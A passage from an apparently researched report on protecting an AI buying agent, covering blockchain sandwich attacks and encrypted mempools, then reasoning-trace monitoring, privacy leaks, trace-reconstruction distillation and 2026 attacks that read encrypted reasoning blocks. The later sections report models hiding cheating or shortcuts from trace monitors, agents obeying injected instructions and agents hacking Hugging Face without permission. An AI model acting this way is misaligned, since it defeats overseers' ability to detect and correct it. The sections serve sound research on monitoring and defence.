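**Reorganised blocks.** Ethereum sometimes drops a block that arrived too late to collect enough votes. By then, the block has spread across the network, so anyone can read its private orders before they execute in a later block. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps in dropped blocks, of which 2,875, or about one in twenty, were then sandwiched. Attackers made a median of 37 dollars when the order hadn't reappeared in the public mempool, and one cent when it had, because more bots then competed for it. An agent can do little about this in advance except set a tight slippage tolerance, which still applies when the order becomes public.

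**Validators.** On Solana, the company Jito ran a service that held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds and let searchers read them before they reached participating validators. The service was in effect a public mempool for part of the network. Half of the attacks in that period happened during the turns of validators with a disproportionate share of attacks. Jito closed the service in March 2024, citing the harm to users, and the Solana Foundation and two large staking pools later withdrew support from validators they linked to sandwiching. By the last period, validators with a disproportionate share accounted for only 2% of attacks.

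**Applications.** Attacks on Solana continued anyway, at around 20,000 a day, and the victims were now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up 41% of victims in the second quarter of 2025, at least 13 times the app's share of swaps. They tend to trade obscure tokens in small pools, which attract attackers, so this doesn't prove that Axiom leaked their orders.

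Axiom had also switched on a protective flag for 98.5% of its users' sandwiched transactions since the flag became available. The flag stops anyone from placing a trade ahead of the order within a Jito bundle. Only about one in six attacks on these flagged orders showed signs of using a Jito bundle, so most attackers probably reached the validators by another route. Users who see "protected" in their settings could easily miss that the protection only applies within Jito bundles.

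In August 2023, a bug in the RPC software exposed pending transactions on Base. One bot was active for 16 days around the incident and succeeded in 99% of its 202 attempts. Users had trusted the sequencer, but their transactions leaked from other computers that handled them.

Another bot on Base probably predicted its victims' trades without seeing their pending orders. Three wallets sold a similar amount of ether about every two minutes, more than 230 times, and the bot traded in the neighbouring blocks. It made money about half the time. Private channels and encryption would not have hidden the schedule, because anyone could work it out from past trades. This is another reason for an agent to vary its timing.

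**Races on Tron.** Bots on Tron seem to read the public mempool and try to get their own purchase to the block producer first. Tron says that its ordering rule stops about 98% of front-running and that the remaining bots mostly fail. The twelve bots in the study made money in 74% to 96% of the sandwiches they completed, but the detection rules can't find races that a bot lost, so the data don't show how often bots win.

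Auctions are spreading to networks with a single sequencer, including Base and Arbitrum. Heimbach and colleagues warn that this could let searchers read orders that previously only the sequencer could read. Someone choosing a channel for an agent therefore needs to check what the wallet and endpoint do with the order, as well as how the blockchain works.

### How much a private channel helps

Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, studied Ethereum in November and December 2024. They classed a transaction as private if an archive of the mempool had no record of it before it executed. They confirmed 117,581 sandwich attacks on public transactions and 2,932 on private ones. One bot carried out about 65% of the attacks on private transactions. The victims of those 2,932 attacks lost about $409,000 in total, with a median loss of $27.

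These counts don't give the risk to a single order, because traders sent more than twice as many swaps privately as publicly. Mancino and Rezzoli's tables allow a rough estimate of that risk. The tables list sandwiched orders separately from other swaps, so the totals below combine the two.

| November and December 2024 | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, including sandwiched orders | 3,654,050 | 8,773,080 |
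| Confirmed victims | 123,030 | 3,126 |
| Victims per 10,000 swaps | 337 | 3.6 |

About one public swap in 30 was sandwiched, compared with one private swap in 2,800. The difference is smaller for an ordinary user, because the private swaps include bot trades that attackers were unlikely to sandwich. If bots made nine in ten of the private swaps, the risk to the rest would be about one in 280, still about a ninth of the public risk.

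The number of private victims is also uncertain. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer private attacks and say the discrepancy comes partly from outages in the mempool archive, which made some public orders look private. But Mancino and Rezzoli's data contain 19,813 private orders that a classification service had labelled as sandwiched. Their stricter checks didn't confirm most of these. Even if all the labels were right, the private rate would be about a seventeenth of the public rate calculated in the same way.

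So a private channel greatly reduces the risk, and the buying agent should normally use one, while keeping its slippage tolerance tight in case an order leaks. Within 60 days of their first public sandwich attack, 37% of victims had sent a private transaction, and the share rose to over 54% among those attacked seven times.

### Hiding the order until its place is fixed

An encrypted mempool would let the agent broadcast the swap to everyone without revealing what it contains. The simplest version relies on a cryptographic commitment, a published code that fixes a message now and lets people check it later. It works in three steps:

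1. The agent publishes a commitment to the swap and pays for a place in the queue.
2. The network fixes the order of the commitments, without anyone but the agent knowing what they stand for.
3. The agent reveals the swap. Everyone checks that it matches the commitment, and it executes in its place.

A front-runner that first learns about the swap in the last step is too late to trade ahead of it. However, the agent can refuse to reveal what it committed to, and so can a front-runner that has made its own commitment.

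Threshold decryption removes that choice by letting a committee decrypt the swap without the sender's cooperation. The sender encrypts the swap with the committee's public key, and each member holds a share of the matching private key. After the network has fixed the order of transactions, each member uses their share to compute a partial decryption and publishes it. Once enough members, say 67 out of 100, have done so, anyone can combine the results and read the swap. If too few take part, the swap stays encrypted.

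A straight line shows why fewer shares than the threshold are useless. If the secret is 7, it can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 4x. One member gets the point (1, 11), another gets (2, 15) and a third gets (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find 7 where x is zero. One member alone can't, because lines through a single point can have any value there. Each additional member required adds a term to the equation, so requiring three takes a curve. Real schemes use arithmetic on remainders, which ensures that a single share gives no hint of the secret.

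The firm still has to place some trust in the committee, because enough members could collude to read the swap early or block it by staying offline. But it only has to trust that most members won't do either, rather than trust every builder or searcher who sees the order.

*SoK* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), a survey of these schemes, describes how they have improved. Newer ones let a committee decrypt many transactions together, with less communication, and avoid the elaborate ceremony for jointly creating a key. Users no longer have to encrypt for one particular block. Some early schemes could expose an order that missed its block, and designers have worked on keeping such orders secret.

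The survey's main criticism of all the current proposals is that encryption also suppresses the auctions that pay users refunds. Nobody can bid to back-run an order in the same block if nobody can read it until its place is fixed. The firm may lose nothing on a swap in the only pool for its pair, but the lost refund could matter on a large swap of popular tokens.

### LUCID, the main proposal for Ethereum

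Developers suggest changes to Ethereum in numbered documents called Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs), and two recent ones would add an encrypted mempool. The *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* for EIP-8105 describes an optional design that could work with different kinds of encryption and would keep the blockchain running if the key holders failed. The EIP-8105 team then gave its "full support" to a rival, EIP-8184, known as LUCID.

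Elowsson, Florentine and Ma (2026), in *EIP-8184*, avoid choosing a threshold scheme because they know of none that meets Ethereum's needs. Among other things, it would have to work without a trusted setup, keep encrypted messages small, and have a credible path to security against quantum computers. LUCID instead combines encryption with a commitment to the key. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, with one block in each, and a swap would take two of them:

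1. The agent encrypts the swap and broadcasts it with a ticket. The ticket pays the fees and contains a commitment to the key. A different account can sign it, so the ticket need not identify the firm.
2. A builder includes the ticket in its bid to build the block. Tickets that offer a higher "top-of-block" fee come first.
3. The network accepts the bid, which fixes the order. Whoever holds the key can now publish it.
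4. A committee of validators votes on which keys arrived in time.
5. The next block begins with the decrypted swaps, in the order already fixed. They can use up to an eighth of its capacity.

The sender can keep the key or leave it with a "key publisher", such as a company or a threshold committee. A firm that keeps the key doesn't have to trust anyone else with the order, but its software has to be online to release the key within seconds. A key publisher that can read the swap early is in much the same position as the operator of a private channel. Elowsson's *LUCID*, the original design post, leaves key publishers to choose their encryption method and publish instructions for senders.

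This flexibility would also help an overseer. If the firm's checking service created the key and kept it from the agent, the service could veto the swap even after the network had fixed the swap's place. The veto would cost the firm the fees, and it depends on the right to withhold a key, which worries LUCID's critics.

### The option to withhold

An attacker who guesses that an encrypted order is the firm's swap can pay for the place just ahead of it and submit an encrypted purchase. When the firm's key becomes public, the attacker releases its own key if the guess was right and withholds it otherwise. Elowsson and colleagues call this probabilistic front-running.

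LUCID makes it expensive. A sender who reveals gets back 127/128 of the top-of-block fee, and one who withholds loses all of it. If the attack would earn G and the guess is right with probability p, the attacker breaks even at a fee of

f = pG / ((1 − p) + p/128).

Elowsson and colleagues use this formula for traders who wait to see where prices move before revealing, but it applies equally well to an attacker guessing at an order. For example, the filter payment would earn an attacker about 90 dollars at a 1% tolerance. If the attacker is right half the time, the firm has to offer a fee of about 89 dollars to make the attack unprofitable, and it gets back all but 70 cents. If the attacker is right nine times in ten, the fee has to be about 757 dollars, of which the firm loses about 6. An agent with predictable habits would therefore have to tie up more money to get the same protection.

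The sender can also limit how many encrypted orders may execute before its own. An attacker with several orders ahead of the sender's can choose which of them to reveal, and each additional order doubles the number of possible combinations. A stricter limit is safer, but the sender may have to outbid more people to stay within it.

The most detailed criticism came in June 2026 from the cryptographer Gottfried Herold, in *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs*. He mainly objects that these measures only make an attack harder. The right fee depends on how well the attacker can guess, which the sender can hardly know. Grouping orders into a bundle combines their fees, but a bundle is also more likely to contain something worth attacking. Traders who profit from price differences between exchanges would also compete for the first places, since LUCID lets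 them commit to a trade and decide a few seconds later whether they still want it.

Herold also raises a problem with the committee that votes on the keys. If 45% of its members say a key arrived in time, 45% say it didn't, and the rest send contradictory votes, the next builder can choose whether to include the swap. Members who expect to build the next block could sell that choice. Elowsson and colleagues acknowledge in the proposal that someone could bribe the committee, but note that the committee can't reorder transactions or add new ones.

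He also doubts that ordinary users could use LUCID safely. They would need to pay from an account that nobody can link to them, because knowing who sent an order makes its contents much easier to guess. They would also have to choose a fee, a limit and a key holder. Wallets would probably make these choices for them, and might pick a key publisher that pays the wallet's developers. An agent could handle the settings more easily than a person, but it would still need money in an unlinked account, and sending that money from the firm's wallet would reveal the link.

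Elowsson agreed with most of this in a reply. He thought that unlinkable accounts were probably harder to create than people had recognised, and that the limits of the protection would need to be clearly publicised. He corrected a claim about how the fee works, and Herold changed the text. Herold takes no firm position on adopting LUCID, but he thinks the realistic choice for now is some version of it or nothing, because every alternative has a serious defect. Encryption that takes a set time to break can't be timed precisely enough, secure hardware has a "questionable security track record", and no threshold scheme is good enough yet.

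Other objections concern demand. *Hegota Headliner*, by Elowsson, Ma and Florentine, proposed LUCID for an upgrade. A commenter called DataAlways predicted that wallets wouldn't adopt it, because they care about speed, good prices and refunds, and LUCID would make all three worse. The original version also charged users for computing capacity they reserved but didn't use.

LUCID's designers replied that auctions could still operate through it, with the auction as key publisher, and that on-chain programs could find good prices when the swap executes. They conceded that the charging rule might be too strict, and the later draft refunds most of the cost of unused capacity. The team at Shutter, which develops encrypted mempools, argued that LUCID would be worthwhile even if few people used it, because it would give them an alternative to private channels. That seems right for someone whom builders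 refuse to serve, but an agent whose private orders already get through cheaply has less reason to switch.

Developers spent the spring and summer looking for a way to prevent senders from withholding the key. According to an update in the *EIP-8184* discussion thread, they found no convincing alternative, mainly because it had to be secure against quantum computers. A later contributor to the thread proposes that the sender split the key into shares, encrypt each one for a different committee member with existing quantum-resistant methods, and attach them to the order. The network would accept the key only from the committee, so a sender who changed their mind couldn't stop the swap.

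This would avoid the need for a new kind of encryption, but each order would use more bandwidth because it would have to carry a share for every member. It wouldn't stop members from colluding or taking bribes, a problem that Jannik Luhn of Shutter had raised about such committees. It also wouldn't settle the next builder's choice when the votes on a key are split.

### Where the proposals stand

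Ethereum hasn't accepted either proposal for an upgrade. LUCID was proposed as a main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam. In *h is for hardness*, a group of developers opposed this because the idea was new, few blockchains had used encrypted mempools at scale, and details such as an order's computing limit would remain visible. They asked for six to twelve months of discussion and prototypes, and were open to reconsidering LUCID for the following upgrade.

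According to the *EIP-8081* discussion thread, developers chose FOCIL as the main feature and declined LUCID. FOCIL would let groups of validators list transactions that the next block must include, so that a builder couldn't exclude them. A declined main feature can't be proposed again until the next upgrade. In November 2026, the official list for Hegotá, which Beiko, Stokes and colleagues (2025) maintain in *EIP-8081*, included neither EIP-8184 nor EIP-8105 among the changes under consideration.

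On 3 December, developers agreed to remove FOCIL from Hegotá and concentrate on protection against quantum computers, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the news site Unchained. The developers still have to ratify the decision. LUCID's draft builds on FOCIL's lists, although Elowsson and colleagues say that a first version could work without them. Glamsterdam has been delayed, tentatively to 26 January 2027, and developers are considering spring or summer for Hegotá. A firm that deploys a buying agent on Ethereum now should plan to use private channels through at least the first half of 2027.

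## Reasoning traces: what monitors and attackers get from them

A private channel hides the firm's swap from searchers, but the agent's model has already written the plan, including the price ceiling, into its reasoning trace. If the firm uses a commercial model, the provider decides whether the firm can read any of that trace.

### Why a monitor can learn from a trace

About forty researchers, many of them from the leading AI companies, make the case for reading traces in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They give two reasons why it can work.

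On hard tasks, models need to write down their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can only get back to an early one if the model writes it out and reads it back, so any long enough chain of steps has to pass through the trace. People can usually understand the trace because models learn from human writing.

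On easier tasks, models often don't need a reasoning trace but tend to write one anyway. Training could change this tendency.

Models that fall for a prompt injection have written things like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that sees only actions might not be able to tell the buying agent's payment to a fraudster from any other payment to a new seller, but the trace would show why the agent made it. The monitor can enforce a spending cap without the trace, though.

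Korbak and colleagues don't claim that a clean trace proves good behaviour. The model may leave the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the trace, and some harmful actions take little reasoning. A trace that reveals bad intent is therefore much stronger evidence of bad behaviour than a clean trace is of good behaviour.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A trace can also mislead a reader when the model isn't concealing anything. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on computer-generated school maths problems for which a program can check every step. All the training traces were valid. On problems as long as those in training, almost every correct answer came with a valid trace. The hardest test problems needed 23 operations, while those in training needed at most 15. The model got 58% of these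 hardest problems right, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic, and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities, which someone skimming the trace could easily miss.

Models could learn from broken traces. One model was trained on traces with about a tenth of the material scrambled. None of its own traces passed the check, but it got 60% of the hardest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces.

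These results don't show how often a large commercial model writes an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues tested whether the steps justified the answer, not whether they matched what the model did internally. Still, the firm should be most careful with traces from unfamiliar tasks. If the agent picks the right seller in an unusual market, a neat calculation in the trace doesn't prove that the agent used it to choose.

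OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that a trace can be useful without being fully faithful to the model's internal reasoning, as long as it lets a monitor tell certain things, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. A monitor can stop a payment because of a warning sign alone, but an investigator trying to learn why the agent overpaid needs the trace to show the actual cause.

### How well monitoring works in 2026

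Davies and Bearman (2026) break monitoring down into five conditions in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model must need the trace for complex reasoning, and the trace must be readable and reflect the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and it must do better by reading the trace than by watching actions alone.

The third condition can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test:

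- The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Testers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.
- The model may need to write the text in order to compute, while the words themselves don't describe the computation. Testers alter the trace and see whether the answer suffers as expected.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Testers paraphrase the trace and see whether performance drops.

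Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. At least one company had reported on each of the five conditions, but no company had reported on all five or published a full set of faithfulness tests. They also measure different things, so outsiders can't easily compare the companies.

The companies' own reports suggest that monitoring is getting harder. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and that it could complete many more tasks without a reasoning trace. This weakens the more dependable of the two reasons Korbak and colleagues gave. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still considered its traces legible and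 informative.

Another worry is that models are getting better at controlling what they write in their traces. A model would probably need this ability to hide something from monitors, though it won't necessarily use it that way. OpenAI found the ability substantially higher in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind reported that Argon's was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, after allowing for the length of the trace, but this comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

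Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra and released the model anyway. The technology news site TNW (2026) noted that the people arguing over the release had earlier agreed on what developers should do. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had both signed the 2025 paper. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitoring.

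### What a rival can learn from traces

Rival developers want traces for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on another's outputs. A trace shows the student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of training material in experiments with open models. Its averages imply that a student trained on real traces scores about twice as high on maths and coding tests as one trained on answers alone, and about 30% higher than one trained on summaries.

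Hiding the traces doesn't fully prevent this. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, reconstruct plausible traces from what a closed model shows its users:

1. The attacker collects questions, traces and answers from an open model, and has another model summarise the traces.
2. The attacker trains an "inversion model" to write the full trace from the question, the summary and the answer.
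3. The attacker asks the closed model many questions and gives its summaries and answers to the inversion model.
4. The attacker trains a student on the reconstructed traces.

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the target, at a cost of about $173 for 10,000 questions. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The table shows the student's scores on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry. The inversion model in the last two rows was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

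| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Traces reconstructed from summaries and answers | 76.0% | 43.7% |

The student scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training on reconstructed traces, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. Part of that gap exists because training on answers lowered the student's score from 71.2%. Reconstructed traces raised the untrained student's score by 4.8 points, while R1's own traces, which the attacker already had, raised it by one point. On JEEBench, the reconstructed traces were no better than R1's. R1 is roughly as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so the attacker had little to gain from the closed model.

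The attack had a larger advantage over the alternatives when the attacker's open model was weak. When that model was a much smaller version of R1, training on its own traces lowered the MATH500 score to 63.2%, while training on the reconstructed traces raised it to 73.2%. A company whose model is well ahead of every open one therefore has the most to lose. Withholding summaries as well would help somewhat, since they account for most of the gain on MATH500.

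*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a better student model doesn't prove that the attacker recovered the closed model's real reasoning. A rival can still use the reconstructed traces if they teach well. But a seller who wants to know the most a buying agent will pay needs the real figure, and a reconstructed trace might contain a believable but wrong one. Hiding traces may therefore protect the firm's secrets better than it protects the model's skills.

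Another reason for providers to hide traces is that a model may work through dangerous information before refusing to give it. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found hazardous material in the hidden reasoning behind answers that safely refused a request. A user who can read the trace can get such material even if the provider filters the answer.

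### Private data in traces

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models acting as personal assistants keep private data out of their traces. They wrote 20 fictional user profiles with 26 details each, such as name, age and health conditions. For each of eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment, they asked the model whether it should share each detail, for a total of 4,160 prompts. A doctor may need to know the user's age, for example, but a restaurant doesn't.

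One study tested 13 open models. Eight were reasoning models, which were instructed to replace private details in their traces with placeholders such as "<name>". Most used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one private detail.

Green and colleagues then read 100 of the leaking traces. In about three quarters of them, the model had repeated the detail the question was about. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Leaving out the ceiling would be even harder for the buying agent, because it has to compare every offer with that number.

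Private details can leak from the trace in two ways. The first is by accident, when a model finishes its answer and keeps reasoning in the text the user sees. On average, 5.55% of answers contained this stray reasoning, and one model's rate was 26.4%. If the buying agent did this in a message to seller B, the seller could read the ceiling.

The second is an attack in which Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat any earlier text that began with a typical opening for a trace, such as "Okay,". In 24.7% of cases on average, the attack revealed at least one private detail that the same trick didn't extract from the model's instructions.

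When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 175, privacy in the answers improved by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. The models also shared details that the task required less often. The researchers then tried replacing every private detail in the trace before the model wrote its answer. This improved privacy in the answers by 3 points on average, but reduced the models' success at sharing the right details by 8 points.

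Most of these tests used single questions rather than long tasks, and none used a closed model. The problem persists in newer open models. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four model families on protected records about other people. In 3% to 49% of replies, protected information appeared only in the trace. Turning on reasoning reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed records when the traces were counted too. Again, telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

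### What providers show

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw traces and showed users a summary instead. It argued that traces could be valuable for monitoring, but only if the model could write them freely. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the traces to follow its policies or please users, and it didn't want to show users traces without that training. It acknowledged that competition was also a reason.

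The other large closed providers now do much the same. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned the full trace in an encrypted block, with either a readable summary or no readable text. The customer's software sends the block back with the next request, so the model can continue its reasoning without the provider storing the trace. The encryption is meant to keep customers from reading or changing the trace, but Panfilov and colleagues found a way to read it.

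Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't hide traces in this way. Someone who runs DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 or the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 on their own computers can read everything the model writes. The same is true of Google's Gemma 4, although Google hides the traces of its Gemini models. Xiaomi's MiMo models also have accessible traces.

Closed providers sometimes let specialists see the raw traces they withhold from others. Several developers shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators access when a specific safety question justifies it. Davies and Bearman want access to become routine for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Outsiders can't check the companies' monitoring figures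 without the traces.

The table compares the main options from the point of view of a firm that uses a closed model.

| What the provider does | Who can monitor the reasoning | What a rival posing as a customer gets | Risk to private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the full trace | The provider and the firm | Ready-made training data | Anyone who sees the firm's logs can read it |
| Shows a summary | The provider; the firm sees only what the summary includes | Enough to reconstruct useful traces | Lower, but the summary may repeat private details |
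| Shows nothing | The provider | Answers, from which it can reconstruct less useful traces | Mostly limited to the provider and anyone who breaks in |
| Deletes the trace after use | A monitor that reads it in time | Whatever the provider showed before deleting it | Lower, if no copies remain |

A provider can combine deletion with any of the other options. Deletion protects the firm if someone later breaks into the provider's systems, or if the provider itself becomes a competitor. But it also removes evidence that investigators would want after an incident. If the provider has sent the customer an encrypted copy, deleting its own copy isn't enough.

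### Does hiding traces keep them honest?

An argument OpenAI made in 2024 has become one of the main safety reasons for hiding traces. If customers can read a trace, some will complain about rude, alarming or legally awkward passages. The company can stop the complaints by training the model to write nicer traces. But the model may then learn to leave things out of its traces while behaving as before, and the monitor would lose the evidence it relied on.

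Good evidence supports the last step. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers rewarded models partly on whether a monitor found signs of cheating in their traces. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but too much led them to hide their intentions while still cheating at a significant rate. Since it is hard to tell when this has happened, the researchers suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement in behaviour to keep the traces informative.

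Google reported a similar result from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

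These results show that training on traces can teach a model to hide things, but not that letting customers read traces leads companies to train on them. No customer was involved in Google's mistake, so keeping traces private isn't enough to protect them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other threats that keeping traces private doesn't address. For example, training a model's answers can also change its traces, because the same model writes both. Researchers also disagree about how much damage ordinary training does. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier findings on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as inconsistent.

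A company could also show its traces and promise not to train on them. Outsiders would need access to its training process to check that promise, but they would need the same access to check a company that hides its traces. Even measuring traces creates some temptation to train on them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores how easily readers can follow a trace and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains, and warns developers not to train models to raise those scores.

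Showing customers summaries instead of traces partly solves this problem. If customers complain about a summary, the company can change how it writes summaries without changing the trace. But customers then have to trust that the summary includes what they would have wanted to see. Korbak and colleagues considered the arguments for and against showing traces to users and made no recommendation.

### The case for more readers

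The buying firm is also an overseer, and it knows things that the provider's monitor doesn't. Suppose the agent writes that it chose seller B because B's website describes B as the firm's approved supplier. That reason would look sensible to the provider, but someone at the firm would know that the firm has no approved supplier, and that the claim is either a mistake or an attempt to trick the agent. A summary that says "compared sellers and chose B" would hide the problem from the firm.

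Relying on the provider also means relying on its monitor to be running. Davies and Bearman describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, arguably the most serious publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time. METR's testers have separately found gaps in what such systems cover. A second reader of the traces, using separate software, would give some protection against both problems.

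Hidden traces also limit research. Green and colleagues studied only open models, partly because many closed ones don't reveal their raw traces. Outsiders therefore know more about private data in the traces of open models than in those of the most widely used commercial ones. Schneier argues that public scrutiny is the best way to find faults in an algorithm. His argument also applies to traces, at least to the parts that show how the model works rather than what a particular user wants.

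Letting more people read an agent's reasoning traces may not catch many more problems. Few customers will read thousands of words of reasoning for every purchase, and those who do may be misled by a plausible but invalid trace. But a firm can have a program read its own agent's traces and flag anything suspicious. This doesn't require access to anyone else's traces or public access to the firm's.

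A provider can't easily tell an honest customer from a rival who has opened an account to collect training data, so if it shows every customer their own reasoning traces, rivals will get traces too. If the firm runs an open-weight model itself, it can monitor full traces without depending on the provider's decision. But it would also have to keep the traces from sellers, and the model may be less capable than the best closed ones.

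## Reasoning traces: how encrypted ones were read in 2026

A firm that isn't allowed to read its agent's reasoning traces may still hold them in encrypted blocks that only the provider's models are meant to read. Until OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their systems in the summer of 2026, anyone with an ordinary account could get one of those models to write out the trace in a block, even one from a stranger's conversation.

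### Why customers held the blocks

The buying agent makes many separate requests to its model, which keeps no memory between them. If the firm's software didn't send the earlier trace back, the model might have to work out again why it had ruled out seller C.

A provider that encrypts its reasoning traces and leaves them with the customer doesn't have to pay to store them, and it can serve customers who pay for a service that retains none of their data. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes coming across these encrypted traces in May, when an error message mentioned a "signature" on his agent's thinking.

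The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption. The provider encrypts the trace with a secret key and attaches a tag calculated from the key and the contents. Nobody without the key can read the trace, and if anyone changes a character, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects the block. The tag can also protect "associated data", such as the model's name, which stays readable but can't be changed undetected.

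None of this shows who is sending the block back or in which conversation. To check that, the provider has to make the tag cover the customer and the conversation.

### Blocks that worked in any account

When Matthew Green altered an encrypted block, he always got an error. But providers accepted old, unaltered blocks out of order, in different sessions and even in different accounts. OpenAI also accepted blocks from one model in another, while Anthropic was stricter. He concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers, including those who had asked it to retain no data.

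An accepted block usually had no visible effect. But in one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the same number came up unprompted when he sent the block to a new session on another account, so the model had clearly read the block. He couldn't use this to read blocks at will, though. If he had told the first session to keep something secret, the model mostly kept it secret in the second session too.

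He had more success without reading the blocks. A block gets longer the more the model thinks, and how much it thinks can depend on a secret. He used this to extract secrets from an application's instructions, one bit at a time, although the model refused to state them. The response time gave a similar signal, so an attacker wouldn't need to see the block. A seller might infer the buying agent's price ceiling this way. If the agent rejects offers above 9.50 immediately but compares lower offers with rival quotes, it takes longer to reply to the lower ones. Better encryption wouldn't help, but the firm could send every reply after the same delay.

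Matthew Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programmes. By his account, OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce what he reported, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might tell developers to be more careful. He thought this was reasonable, but still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before someone found a use for them.

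### A weaker model reads a stronger model's trace

In August, Panfilov and colleagues showed that an attacker could read a strong model's encrypted reasoning block by getting a cheaper model from the same provider to copy out its contents. Providers train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their traces, but their cheaper models could read the same blocks and often had weaker protections. Safeguards that watched for suspicious requests to the strong model could not detect the attack, because that model took no part in the copying.

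In July 2026, every Gemini model tested could use any other's blocks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from one another and from earlier generations. Claude models could also use one another's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which only Fable 5 could use. Before the paper came out, Anthropic had evidently found a way to prevent other models from using a model's blocks, but hadn't applied it to its other models.

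Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the decoded ones, so they compared the decoded traces' lengths with the reasoning token counts that providers report for billing. On 120 programming problems per model, the median decoded trace was as long as the original for all three providers, and 82% to 89% of traces were within 5% of the original length, depending on the provider. A matching length doesn't prove that the words are right, and the researchers say they can't verify every token. But a rival wouldn't need perfect copies to train a model, and decoding 10,000 traces would have cost about $720.

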